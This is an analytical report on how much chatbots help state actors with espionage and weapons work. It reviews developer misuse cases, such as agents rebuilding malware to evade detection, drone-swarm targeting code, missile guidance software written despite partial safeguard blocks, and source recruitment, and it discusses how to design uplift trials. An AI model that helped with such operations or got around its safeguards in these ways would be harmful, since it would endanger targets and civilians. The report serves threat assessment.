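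A chatbot's refusals can look like a lack of ability. Half of the people with AI in the hacking trial met refusals, and 40 per cent of those people had to follow up at least three times. Mahato found that two of Anthropic's models refused about a third of a set of legitimate biology questions, while two models from other companies refused none. Two trials of the same task could therefore produce different results because they used different companies' chatbots. Hong and colleagues avoided some of this problem by using models without safety classifiers. To measure both how much the model can help and how much its safeguards reduce that help, an assessor needs one group with the safeguards on and another with them off.

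A task that is too easy also hides uplift. If 95 per cent of people succeed with a search engine, a chatbot can add at most five percentage points. Hong's trial and the harder hacking tasks had the opposite problem, because almost everyone failed. A pilot with a few dozen people would usually reveal either problem, though Hong and colleagues ran pilot tests and still underestimated how hard novices would find the work.

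Finally, graders may reward good writing instead of good analysis. In Zhang's trial, the novices with AI wrote answers that were slightly less clear but about 38 words longer, with more step-by-step lists. A grader may mistake the length and lists for expertise, or guess from them who had the chatbot. Gupta and colleagues' staff removed remarks that revealed the model, and told graders not to mark down a plan for using short bullet points. For an intelligence report, the assessor can also have graders check each claim against its source before marking the whole report. Another option is to give the reports to people playing the minister and record how often they make the right decision.

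## Recorded use of chatbots for spying on other states

Chatbot developers sometimes catch people who appear to be using their products to spy, and publish accounts of what those people did. These accounts describe real operations against real targets, whereas uplift trials can only use stand-ins for working spies. But nobody ran the same operations without a chatbot, so an assessor has to infer the baseline from whatever else is known about the actor.

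### How to read a misuse case

A case can be judged by what the actor did, what the chatbot contributed, what the actor could do before, and what resulted. Suppose a developer reports that the Maravia office wrote 48 reports last year with its chatbot. The chatbot may have made little difference. The office may have written 45 reports the year before, the chatbot may only have corrected the grammar, and the minister may not have read any of them.

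A developer can usually say what the actor did and what the chatbot contributed, because it has records of the conversations. The developer knows much less about what the actor could do before opening an account. The results often appear where the developer can't see them, such as in a victim's mailbox or a minister's briefing.

A chatbot can help an actor in three ways. It can do clerical work that the actor's own people could have done, such as formatting a briefing. It can replace missing staff by doing a trained person's job, such as translating from Arabic, for an actor who has no such person. It can also provide a new capability, meaning one that the actor could not have hired, bought or learned in any reasonable time.

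Anthropic looks for uplift in speed, scale and depth. Speed is how quickly an actor works, measured by the ratio of times T. Scale is how many targets the actor can handle, which corresponds roughly to the number of attempts, n. Depth is the least precise term, but it can be read as how far the actor gets with each target, for example how much of a stolen archive he reads. None of the three covers accuracy, so a service that profiles ten times as many people and gets a third of them wrong would still do well on scale.

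Anthropic reports criminal break-ins that took only two or three hours, but that speed counts as uplift only if the same people used to need longer.

### What developers miss, and what they choose to publish

Anthropic published only its most notable cases, so its report leaves out routine uses, such as a foreign official using a chatbot to summarise newspapers. If routine uses are common, they could matter more in total than the notable ones. Careful users are also harder to catch. Anthropic says of biology that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often not very sophisticated, and the same is probably true of espionage.

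Each company also sees only how its own chatbot is used. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed one actor it had disrupted was the same one Anthropic had recently described, which suggests the actor was using both companies' products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language users who used ChatGPT to research what they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not tell whether they went on to automate anything. A company that sees only part of an operation may underestimate how much AI helped, or credit its own chatbot with work that another one did.

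Developers often have to rely on what users wrote about their own results. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators of a Russian propaganda campaign asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. Intelligence contractors reporting to paying clients have the same reason to exaggerate their results.

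Investigators usually have to infer who the users are, too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that users who claimed to work for a Hong Kong firm were probably in mainland China, partly because they wrote in simplified characters and kept mainland business hours. In its 2025 report, OpenAI declined to attribute a group of Korean-language accounts to North Korea, although their activity fitted what researchers know of North Korean hackers. A wrong identification also distorts the estimate of uplift, because an assessor who mistakes a contractor for a major intelligence service will assume that the contractor could have done nearly everything without help.

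Finally, developers' interests can affect what they report. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese campaigns. One blamed AI data centres for high electricity prices, and the other criticised American technology policy and seemed to have links to false claims about OpenAI itself. Neither attracted much genuine attention, but OpenAI called the targeting significant. The findings may be accurate, but a neutral observer might not have devoted a report to these campaigns. Developers generally have a reason to overstate what a spy achieved, because they want their chatbots to look powerful, but also to understate it, because they want them to look well guarded.

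### Four cases from Anthropic's report

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes four espionage cases in enough detail to classify Claude's contribution to each. The judgements in the table are rough and are not Anthropic's.

| Case | Clerical help | Work of missing staff | New to the actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese team studying microwave weapons | Drafting and editing briefings | Research across many databases | Perhaps identifying a hidden supplier, if the answer was right |
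| Recruitment near Uyghur units in Syria | Organising records, formatting reports | An Arabic linguist and some analysts | Conversation in Syrian dialect, for this operator |
| Russian espionage in Ukraine and Europe | Organising stolen data | Programmers and some hackers | Perhaps the pace of replacing detected tools |
| Iranian profiling of Israelis | Filling in profiles | Research assistants | No clear evidence |

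### Chinese briefings on microwave weapons

In the case that Anthropic labels GTG-17003, a user in China asked Claude over dozens of sessions about directed-energy weapons, which damage a target with concentrated energy, such as microwaves, instead of a projectile. One of the weapons, a vehicle-mounted microwave weapon for use against drone swarms, had become public only days earlier. The user, who claimed to edit an internal defence publication and lead a team of three, had Claude draft Chinese-language briefings for restricted circulation among senior party, military or state security officials.

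One of the team's reports, on a foreign military's microwave programmes, ran to 23 pages. Other briefings came with appendices of about 45 pages and a checklist for a further year of monitoring. The research used more than a dozen public and commercial databases, with sources ranked by credibility. The team also had Claude draft public disclosure requests to the foreign military's own programme office.

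Much of this was clerical help. A defence editor's job is to produce briefings, and this one had presumably done so without Claude. Searching a dozen databases and reading foreign technical material is more like the work of research assistants, and a team of three might well have none. The main gain was probably speed, since a briefing is more useful to a general within days of an announcement than months later. But Anthropic does not say how long the team used to take, so nobody outside can calculate T.

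The search for a supplier comes closer to a new capability. The team wanted to know which microwave-generating device a particular weapon used and who made it, so that China could copy the weapon and develop defences against it. With Claude's help, the team assigned probabilities to the candidates, revised them as it learned more, and used published ownership records to trace suppliers whose connections had been deliberately obscured. If the team reached the right answer, the case is a real example of the mosaic effect.

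Anthropic does not report whether the answer was right, and the team may not know either. A probability of 70 per cent is useful only if about seven in ten such judgements are correct. A team that never learns the true answers can't check this, and its readers may trust the number too much.

Anthropic calls the team's methods "state-grade" because its research and analysis were broad and sophisticated. But in discussing hacking in the same report, Anthropic warns that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation. The warning also applies to written intelligence, since Claude can give an amateur's report the layout, source rankings and vocabulary of a professional one. If the team supplied these methods itself, it was already skilled and Claude mostly saved it time. The uplift was larger if Claude suggested them, but the documents are then weaker evidence that a state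 was involved.

### Recruiting sources in Syria

The operator in Anthropic's case GTG-14010, who worked in Chinese, sought information about Uyghur units that had recently joined Syria's new army. The Chinese government regards these units as terrorist groups. He had already used other tools to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude helped him turn these into Chinese-language records, link accounts across platforms and profile people who might be open to an approach. Over several days, he then tried to recruit people who seemed to have access to the units, offering some of them money for reports.

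He knew no Arabic. Claude drafted his messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in and advised him during the conversations. It did the work of a linguist and some of the work of an experienced colleague, which let him hold conversations he could not have held alone.

The Chinese state, however, already had this capability, since China has Arabic speakers. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for state security. If he would otherwise have hired a linguist, Claude saved him a fee and perhaps a few weeks. If he couldn't find one he trusted with secret work, the approach might never have happened without Claude. The conversations don't show which is true, so the case can support either a small or a large estimate of uplift.

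The operator also had no way to tell whether the messages sounded right. He asked Claude to check their dialect, military vocabulary and likely effect on the reader. But Claude had helped write them, so its review could easily miss the same mistakes it had missed while writing, such as an odd phrase that a Syrian soldier might notice at once.

Anthropic calls this the most operationally mature of the surveillance cases it found. It suspects the operator was preparing to hand his contacts to a case officer, the intelligence officer who manages a source. Anthropic does not report that anyone agreed to inform. Claude refused several of the most serious requests, including help with covert interrogation.

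Some of the operator's possible leverage came from the Chinese state. He picked targets who still had family in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Anthropic points out that he could use those relatives to pressure the targets only with the cooperation of China's domestic security services. A private person with the same chatbot might have found the relatives but could not have threatened them in the same way.

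### Russian espionage in Ukraine and Europe

The best evidence of results comes from GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. The operators planned, scouted or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies. Most were in Ukraine or elsewhere in Europe.

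The operators obtained email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. They copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Unlike the Chinese team's briefings, much of this information could not have been obtained through public research.

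If the identification is right, though, Midnight Blizzard was already breaking into governments before chatbots could write useful code. The gain from AI was that each operation needed less labour. The operators used AI at every stage, from choosing whom to deceive to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and spent much of their time improving the automated routines.

Anthropic reports that the group had AI agents watch for security products detecting its malicious software and rebuild the software until it was no longer detected. Previously, detection slowed attackers because a person had to rebuild the tool. Anthropic's clearest claim about speed is that attackers could now rebuild their tools faster than defenders can respond, but Anthropic adds "at least in theory" and gives no times for either side. The automation changed how the group worked, but its effect on the number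 of successful thefts is unknown.

The stolen drone software is a good example of depth. Intelligence services steal more than their staff can read, and a stolen archive is of little use until someone understands it. The operators spent several days working backwards from the software to the system's design, parts list and suppliers, and to an unannounced product. That sounds quick, but an assessor would want an engineer's estimate of how long the job normally takes.

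The group's thefts belong to the term n₁ × p₁ × h₁ in the formula for extra expected harm. To find the harm from AI, the assessor has to subtract what the group would have stolen without it, which could be most of the total for an experienced state group.

Anthropic notes that Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on one of the methods the group used against hotel guests. Such reports can confirm that a break-in method was in use, but they are less useful for judging how much Claude contributed, which only Anthropic and the operators could see directly.

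### Profiles of Israelis

In case GTG-30004, Anthropic found a user with links to Iran who had built an automated system around Claude to profile people from public sources. The system covered hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, including government officials and private individuals. The user supplied an existing list of targets, and Claude added information about the people on it.

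Anthropic says that Claude sped up the collection and analysis. If an analyst needed roughly three hours to compile a profile by hand, 300 profiles would take 900 hours, or about half of the 1,680 hours the Maravia office has for reports in a year. The saving would be about half a salary, which Iran can afford to pay. The gain is much larger if Iran is short of analysts who read Hebrew, or if the system can rebuild every profile each month, which no analyst would have time to do.

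The harm depends on how the user used the profiles, if at all, which Anthropic does not describe. A profile could help someone write a deceptive email, approach a possible source or find a person to attack. The same user had Claude disguise malicious software in separate sessions, so it is a reasonable guess that the profiles were meant for hacking, but Anthropic treats the profiling and the malware work as parallel projects. Some profiles may also have mixed up two people, as happened in Anthropic's account-linking test.

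### What Google and OpenAI saw

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) covers the last quarter of 2025. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Google's chatbot Gemini to research major defence and cybersecurity companies, including specific technical jobs and their salaries. An Iranian group used it to look up official email addresses and to devise a plausible reason for contacting a target, based on the target's biography. A Chinese group used it to compile information on individuals, including people in Pakistan.

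Google acknowledges that an honest recruiter might research job titles and salaries in the same way. Most of this help was clerical, but the Iranian group also used Gemini for a linguist's work, translating text and explaining unfamiliar phrases.

Google could sometimes link an actor's chatbot use to a later attack. One unidentified group used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account details, and Google soon saw it target all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. This is better evidence of a result than most published cases offer, because it shows that the group used what it had collected. The case doesn't show that any victim was fooled, or that the group couldn't have found the addresses with a search engine. The link was weaker for the Chinese group. Google saw no direct targeting as a result of the research, but the group later included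 similar targets in Pakistan in its campaign.

Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that state hackers had become more productive but had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities". It defined a breakthrough as something that fundamentally changes the threat landscape, so a group could double its output without coming close to one.

OpenAI's report of the same month describes a case that resembles the first steps of recruiting a source. A small set of users, probably in China, had ChatGPT write emails in English from a supposed consulting firm to state-level American officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. The emails invited them to give paid advice. Several governments have warned that foreign intelligence services pose as consultancies in this way, but a real consultancy might send similarly worded emails.

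The users also asked where American federal agencies have their offices and how their staff are distributed among the states, and ChatGPT answered from public sources. ChatGPT gave one user, who claimed to be a beginner at programming, simple instructions for installing face-swapping software. The instructions came from the software's public website and documentation, but they may still have helped a beginner.

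OpenAI could not establish whether the users sent the emails, and it found no sign of a reply. The case therefore shows an attempt and some help with English, which a hired translator could have provided. If the emails were never sent, the help had no effect.

Another case in the report is a rare example of what an actor does without the chatbot's help. A user with connections to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert online campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. His later status reports suggested that his colleagues had run the campaign anyway, without OpenAI's model. This was propaganda rather than spying, and the evidence is the user's own account, but it illustrates that an organisation with hundreds of staff often has another way to do the job.

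### Refined tradecraft or the work of a team?

Developers have described the overall effect very differently. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters in October 2025 that adversaries were using AI "to refine existing tradecraft, not to invent new kinds of cyberattacks", according to Lyngaas and Sciutto's *Suspected Chinese government operatives used ChatGPT to shape mass surveillance proposals*. Scripps News quotes his broader remark that every case OpenAI had disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities".

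The report OpenAI released at the time supports him. One of its cases involved Chinese-language hackers whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks. They used ChatGPT mainly to write deceptive emails in several languages and correct their code. OpenAI judged them technically competent but unsophisticated, and noticed that they left implausible contact details in their emails. In two other hacking cases, it found no evidence that ChatGPT had given the users abilities beyond what public resources offered.

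Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals. Its examples are a hacktivist, several criminals and the Russian espionage operator. Each sustained a campaign that Anthropic believes would have taken many skilled people even a year earlier.

The two companies largely agree about technique. Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations it describes depended on an entirely new method, and that what changed is the cost of an attack. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*) that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient, rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. One person who uses familiar methods to do ten people's work can do something he couldn't do before, without inventing a new kind of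 attack. Flossman's statement about kinds of attack is therefore compatible with Anthropic's claim about staff.

His broader remark is harder to reconcile with it, because replacing nine workers out of ten is not an incremental gain. The dates explain only part of the difference. Flossman was describing operations up to autumn 2025, while Anthropic's report covers December 2025 to August 2026, when people had better models and more experience using them. But Anthropic had already documented autonomous attacks by a suspected state group in November 2025, a month after Flossman spoke.

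How people used the chatbots probably matters more. In one of OpenAI's 2025 cases, a Russian-speaking criminal asked for pieces of code and did the rest of the work elsewhere. OpenAI says he did not use its models to run any of his tools. In most of Anthropic's hacking cases, the model itself carried out or coordinated steps of the attack. Help with one piece of code saves an hour or two, whereas an agent working alone can save most of a working day. Both companies may have described their cases accurately and still given readers opposite impressions of AI in general.

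The cases do not sufficiently support Anthropic's claim that individuals now do the work of teams. One possible example is a group in the Chinese city of Changsha (GTG-10007), which scouted foreign governments' networks, searched for unknown flaws in security software, and ran 13 agents on a schedule to collect published material, including from American military websites. Anthropic identified two of its members as undergraduates, but one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another, so they were hardly beginners. Anthropic says the group's hands-on break-ins concentrated on victims inside China, although the group also obtained citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

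The closest available comparison of an operation before and after it adopted AI concerns a Chinese operation that gathers intelligence on religious leaders across Asia, from Catholic cardinals to the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan. In its overview of surveillance, Anthropic says that a unit that once had many teams of analysts is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. In its detailed account of the case, Anthropic says only that one operator used Claude to do a team's work, not that the team had existed. Claude may have replaced real analysts, saving their salaries or freeing them for other targets, or it may have let the office investigate people it would otherwise have left alone, which is much worse for those people. Either way, the number of investigations doesn't measure how many were accurate.

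Developers could narrow the disagreement by publishing more about each case, starting with how many people carried it out and how long a typical task took them. They could also ask victims what the actor obtained. Few actors leave records of how they worked before they had a chatbot, but security companies have tracked established hacking groups for years, so a good first step would be to compare one group's pace before and after it adopted AI.

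## Recorded use of chatbots for military targeting and weapons

Six operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report came closer to an attack on a foreign military than the spying cases did. In two, users identified targets. Three others involved weapons, and in one a buyer looked for equipment. The users had Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none had a Fable or Mythos model. Anthropic doesn't say which version each user had, so the scores from the simulated drone tests can't show how good the help was in any one case.

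Each project's progress matters as much as what its users asked for, because a project can end with a document, a simulation or a hardware test and never reach a battlefield.

### Iranian handbooks on the US Navy

A user with links to Iran (GTG-30005) had Claude collect and analyse public data about US naval forces in the region and recommend targets. With Claude's help, the user wrote a program to compile targeting handbooks. The material included a roster of American personnel. The user also had Claude gather published research on security flaws in shipboard equipment.

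The project got as far as producing documents. Anthropic doesn't report that an Iranian unit received the handbooks or that anyone used them in an attack on a ship. The company banned the account and shared its findings with government authorities.

The same account was developing software for Iranian state systems, so the user probably had technical experience and an official customer, although Claude helped with that software too. Claude did the work of research assistants, and perhaps of a programmer, on the handbooks. Iran's forces have watched American ships in the Gulf for decades and presumably already know much of what the handbooks contain. The handbooks might be more useful to an allied militia that has weapons but no naval intelligence staff.

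The roster may be the easiest part to use. A ship's recorded position goes out of date when the ship sails, but a list of people could be useful for years to someone sending deceptive emails or looking for possible informants, and neither requires a weapon.

### Chinese software for suppressing air defences

In case GTG-17002, a user in China had Claude build software for electronic warfare, the use of the electromagnetic spectrum to detect, jam or deceive an opponent's radar and communications. The software had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. It estimated what an opponent's radars could detect, ranked sites by value and vulnerability, and assigned jamming flights to them over a campaign of several days. In the American military's targeting cycle, staff do this work after the commander sets the objectives and before aircraft take off.

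Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar site and major air bases. This makes it hard to believe that the software was a general teaching tool. But it doesn't show that anyone had decided to attack, because a default scenario is only what a program loads when it starts, and armed forces plan for many wars that they never fight.

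The work got as far as simulation. Anthropic thinks the user was a defence researcher with links to institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences. Someone in that position would probably know the subject and have colleagues to consult, so Claude mainly replaced programmers. The user had also connected the software to a model on an internal network, so losing access to Claude might not have stopped the software from working.

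Accurate data would have been harder to get than code. An opponent keeps the true performance of its radars secret, and small errors can change a ranking. Suppose the Maravia office ranks shipyards for a visit by multiplying each yard's importance by its chance of delivering late. A yard with an importance of 8 and a 50 per cent chance scores 4.0, ahead of one with an importance of 6 and a 60 per cent chance, which scores 3.6. If the first yard's chance is really 40 per cent, its score falls to 3.2 and the order reverses, but nothing in the program's list would reveal the error. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone checked the Chinese software's results against real equipment.

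### A guided rocket in Yemen

A group in northern Yemen (GTG-87001) was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km, and a set of other missile designs. One design in that set included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which separates from its rocket and glides towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound.

The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write guidance, navigation and control software, which steers a vehicle and keeps it stable in flight. The members ran several copies at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

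The group then fired a guided rocket in a field test. The test appears to have failed, because the members asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon, and it reports no test of the larger missiles.

Anthropic doesn't give the cause of the failure, which could have been the motor or a loose connection rather than Claude's code. The quick return to Claude is more informative, because weapons engineers improve a design by testing it, finding the fault and testing again. Suppose it takes three weeks to build and fire a test rocket, and another two to find the fault and correct the software. If a chatbot cuts those two weeks to two days, each round takes 23 days instead of 35. The programme then runs only about 1.5 times as fast, although the software work goes seven times as fast.

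The group already had rocket hardware and some expertise. It had also built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude, so it could continue part of the work after Anthropic banned its accounts.

The group's other resources depend on who its members were, and Anthropic doesn't name them. JNS's *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic missile guidance* infers from the missile's range that they were probably Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that has fired ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. *Houthis Used AI To Build Weapons. CEO* (Shalev, 2026) points out that Anthropic's report never uses the word "Houthi", and that the Associated Press wrote more cautiously of users in "Houthi-held Yemen". If they were Houthis, their movement already had long-range missiles, and Claude helped it develop its own.

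### A Russian drone swarm

In mid-May 2026, a small team in Russia (GTG-27005) began building software for a swarm of drones that fly into their targets and explode. The project went by the names DronDoc and Serafim. Claude Code wrote and tested software that would let the drones coordinate, keep operating after some were lost, and decide whether to attack, observe or return to base. The design allowed a drone to select a target, including a person, and detonate without a human decision. The team repeatedly used a point in Ukraine's Donetsk region as its demonstration target.

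The project reached hardware tests on a workbench. The team loaded code onto real circuit boards, set up small onboard computers and connected a simulation. Anthropic doesn't report any flights. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* says it is unclear whether the team tested the software in the field. LB.ua's *Росіяни використали Claude для створення системи автономного рою ударних дронів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, leaves open whether the swarm worked or saw combat.

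Anthropic thinks the team were freelancers who did both civilian and military work, not part of the Russian state. They had ties to a regional university and a federal research centre, and claimed funding from the defence ministry and two state technology funds, which Anthropic could not verify. The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, and all the weapons work that Anthropic found went through the ninth. This might mean that one person was doing several specialists' jobs, or only that the team shared a login.

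Claude probably replaced specialists here, since few small teams include experts in computer vision, radio location and low-level programming. But Russia already had drones with AI. According to Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026), Ukrainian military intelligence took apart one such model, the V2U, in June 2025, almost a year before the project began. Anthropic notes that on current Ukrainian drones, too, the operator locks on to a target and the drone flies the last few hundred metres itself. The new part for the Russian army would have been a swarm that coordinates itself and picks its own targets, and tests on a workbench can't show that such a swarm works.

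Telling friend from enemy may be the hardest part. The team trained a program to do this on footage of fighting in Ukraine. Suppose such a program is right 95 per cent of the time and a drone's camera shows 100 people, ten of them enemy soldiers. On average, the program would correctly mark 9.5 of the soldiers and wrongly mark 4.5 of the other 90 people, so about a third of those marked would be civilians or from the drone's own side. An army that accepted this error rate could still use the weapon, which would increase the danger to everyone nearby.

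### A Chinese anti-torpedo proposal

The user in case GTG-17001 wanted the Chinese navy to buy a system for intercepting torpedoes. Anthropic thinks the user was associated with a Chinese arms manufacturer, but could not identify which one. Claude helped write a specification for the fire-control system (the logic that aims and times the weapon's response) and a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. It also used public information to draft a comparison with American systems.

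The user had Claude criticise each draft of the proposal in the role of a hostile expert, then used the criticism to improve the next draft. Claude also wrote parts of the fire-control software and tests for them.

This project was still mostly at the planning stage. The specification was meant to win a manufacturer's approval, with technical certification and operational testing to follow. If the user really worked for an arms manufacturer, they presumably had access to engineers, and Claude replaced proposal writers, reviewers and some programmers. Anthropic says Claude shortened the work but doesn't say by how much.

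A longer, better-written proposal doesn't necessarily describe a better weapon. Claude's criticism could expose gaps in the argument, but it couldn't show how the system would behave at sea. The help might even waste the navy's time if manufacturers can now submit 200 polished pages about a system that doesn't work. The system is also defensive. It would harm a foreign military by protecting Chinese ships from its torpedoes, which is a real military advantage but very different from planning a strike.

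### Purchases for Russian customers

In the Russian procurement case (GTG-27006), a user claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. He wanted German-made instruments for measuring magnetic fields, several thousand solar-cell wafers for spacecraft, and oxygen equipment for aircrew. He also sought computer and encryption systems. He won a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard.

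Claude found intermediaries in other countries, drafted emails in three languages that hid the end user from sellers, and helped automate price research for about 40 items per tender. This was a procurement clerk's work, and the manager already had contacts, customers and an employer. He still needed a willing seller and goods that could get through customs.

It is uncertain how much of this was military. The user said the magnetic instruments were for civilian medical work. For some orders he cited contracts with Russian government and defence customers, but for others Anthropic could not confirm who the customer was.

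The least technical of the six projects may have had the most immediate physical result. The user asked Claude to help change the recipient of an order he said had already shipped. Chatbots usually don't relieve a shortage of equipment, but this case is a partial exception because a chatbot can help a buyer find a willing seller for a component.

### Technology readiness levels

Engineers use technology readiness levels (TRLs) to rate how close a technology, such as a self-docking ferry, is to regular use. NASA began developing the scale in the 1970s, and it now has nine levels.

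| Level | Meaning | A self-docking ferry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers know the basic principles | They understand how wind and current move a hull |
| 2 | Someone has formulated a concept | An engineer describes how a program could dock the ferry |
| 3 | Early experiments support the concept | The program docks a ferry in a simple simulation |
| 4 | The parts work together in a laboratory | The program runs on the ship's computer with simulated sensors |
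| 5 | The parts work in realistic conditions | The computer and real sensors track a quay from a moving boat |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions | A small boat docks itself in a sheltered harbour |
| 7 | A prototype works in real operating conditions | A full-size ferry docks itself on its route, without passengers |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | Inspectors certify the ferry |
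| 9 | The system works in regular service | Passengers use it every day |

The levels in the next table are rough estimates from Anthropic's descriptions and are not the company's own ratings.

| Project | Furthest stage on record | Level | What still had to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian naval handbooks | Documents | Does not apply | Someone with weapons would have to find the ships |
| Chinese air-defence software | Simulation | 3–4 | Checks against real equipment and accurate data |
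| Yemeni guided rocket | Field test that apparently failed | About 4, with an attempt at 6 | A successful flight, then several more |
| Yemeni larger missiles | Development, with no reported test | 2–3 | A first test flight |
| Russian drone swarm | Code on real circuit boards | About 4 | Flights with several drones at once |
| Chinese anti-torpedo system | Proposal and some software | 2–3 | Approval, a prototype and sea trials |
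| Russian purchases | Orders, one described as shipped | Does not apply | Delivery to a military user |

The scale doesn't apply to the handbooks or the purchases, because neither project was developing a technology. The Russian buyer mostly wanted finished products that other people already used.

Where the scale fits, the projects reached level 4 at most. This is roughly what one would expect if chatbots help mainly with writing, calculation and simulation, which make up much of the work at the lower levels. Higher levels require workshops, test ranges and repeated trials. A state that gives its engineers chatbots might therefore see many more projects reach level 4, and then have to choose which ones to test on a range.

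A readiness level also doesn't measure uplift, since without Claude the Russian team might have reached level 4 a year later, or never. The steps between levels take different amounts of time. A good programmer might get from level 3 to level 4 in weeks, while an arms manufacturer can take years to get from level 6 to level 8.

### Outside confirmation

News reports on the Yemeni and Russian drone cases repeat Anthropic's account without adding evidence that the work took place. Militarnyi's information about other Russian drones makes the swarm project more plausible but does not confirm it. JNS identified the Houthis by inference from Anthropic's description.

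Secondhand accounts can also change the facts. JNS writes that the Iranian user's recommendations concerned US Navy facilities in the Middle East, but Anthropic referred to naval forces. The difference matters because ships, unlike bases, can change location.

The National (2026), a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, quotes a user of the social network X who complained that nobody can verify Anthropic's claims and that the media repeat them uncritically. The complaint is fair about the conversations, which outsiders can't read. Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, according to the American radio station WDBO, which gave it a commercial reason to want attention, though being linked to a Yemeni rocket is bad publicity.

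Independent confirmation would most likely come from governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators, which Anthropic names as the groups that usually uncover such programmes. They work from recovered hardware and public sources, so they mostly see weapons already built or used, while a chatbot developer sees plans and failures that may leave no hardware to recover. If the software in a recovered Yemeni rocket matched the code in Anthropic's records, that would confirm the connection, but investigators would still have to estimate what the group could have written by itself.

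### Did Claude replace scarce engineers?

Anthropic says that the Yemeni group used Claude "in place of human software engineers". This is the best evidence in the six cases that a chatbot can make up for a shortage of skilled people, because an armed group in a poor country at war can't easily hire them. The shortage is less obvious in China and Russia, which have many engineers, though a single researcher or a team of freelancers may not be able to get their help.

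Anthropic says that the users in its weapons-development cases already had expertise in the hardware they were writing software for, and access to it, so the evidence doesn't show that Claude can turn people without technical skills into engineers. JNS calls the Yemeni work "vibecoding", which it defines as having a model write software without knowing a programming language, but dividing a guidance program among several agents and recognising a bad result takes some skill. The Free Press Journal's *Yemen Weapons Cell Tied To Houthis Used Claude AI For Missile Guidance* gives a more careful reading, that AI reduced the engineering labour such a programme needs but did not replace its technical base.

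If so, the danger comes mainly from groups that have the hardware but only some of the people they need. That is a narrower danger than the one reported in headlines, but it could still involve dozens of armed groups and many small arms companies.

The lack of a fielded weapon is only mildly reassuring. Anthropic published its most notable cases, so it would probably have included a fielded weapon if it had found one. But the Russian project was at most three and a half months old when the report's coverage ended, and weapons usually take years to develop. Anthropic also says its view of the Yemeni programme is limited, and it can't follow a group that moves to another model. Even with a great deal of help from chatbots, few of these projects would have produced a finished weapon by August 2026.

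### From a plan to a working attack

A plan is only one of the things an attack needs. The attacker also has to know where the target is at the time, have a working weapon within reach of it, and get past its defences. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of a successful attack is:

P = P(good plan) × P(current information) × P(weapon within reach) × P(past the defences)

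Suppose an attack succeeds only if the plan is good and three other steps also work. An armed group has a 50 per cent chance of making a good plan, and its chances at the other steps are 20, 50 and 40 per cent. If a chatbot raises the first figure to 90 per cent, the group's overall chance of success rises from 2 to 3.6 per cent. The same help raises the overall chance of a well-equipped army, with a 90 per cent chance at each of the other steps, from about 36 to 66 per cent. Both chances are multiplied by 1.8, but the group gains 1.6 percentage points and the army gains 29. These numbers are invented, but they show why help with planning can be worth most to those who are already able to carry out the other steps.

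Current information is often the hardest thing to get from public sources. A ship sailing at 20 knots can travel 222 km in six hours, so someone who knows only where it was six hours ago would have to search about 155,000 square kilometres of open sea, an area larger than Greece. Finding the ship takes radar, aircraft, satellites or someone who can see it, none of which a handbook supplies. RAND likewise found in 2004 that public sources were good for choosing a target but poor for the details of an attack.

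Air bases don't move, so a list of them stays accurate for years, and planning software is more useful against them than against ships. But missile batteries can move, crews can switch off their radars, and defenders can put out decoys. After a strike, the attacker has to find out what it hit before deciding whether to strike again.

The tests of Claude and Kimi don't establish how much a model could help with current information. Anthropic's testers mostly measured how well models locate people in large cities, and left the task of finding a target almost immediately on a thinly populated battlefield to future research. A model might help a lot with that task if a state has plenty of satellite pictures and too few people to examine them, but an armed group with no pictures would have nothing for the model to examine.

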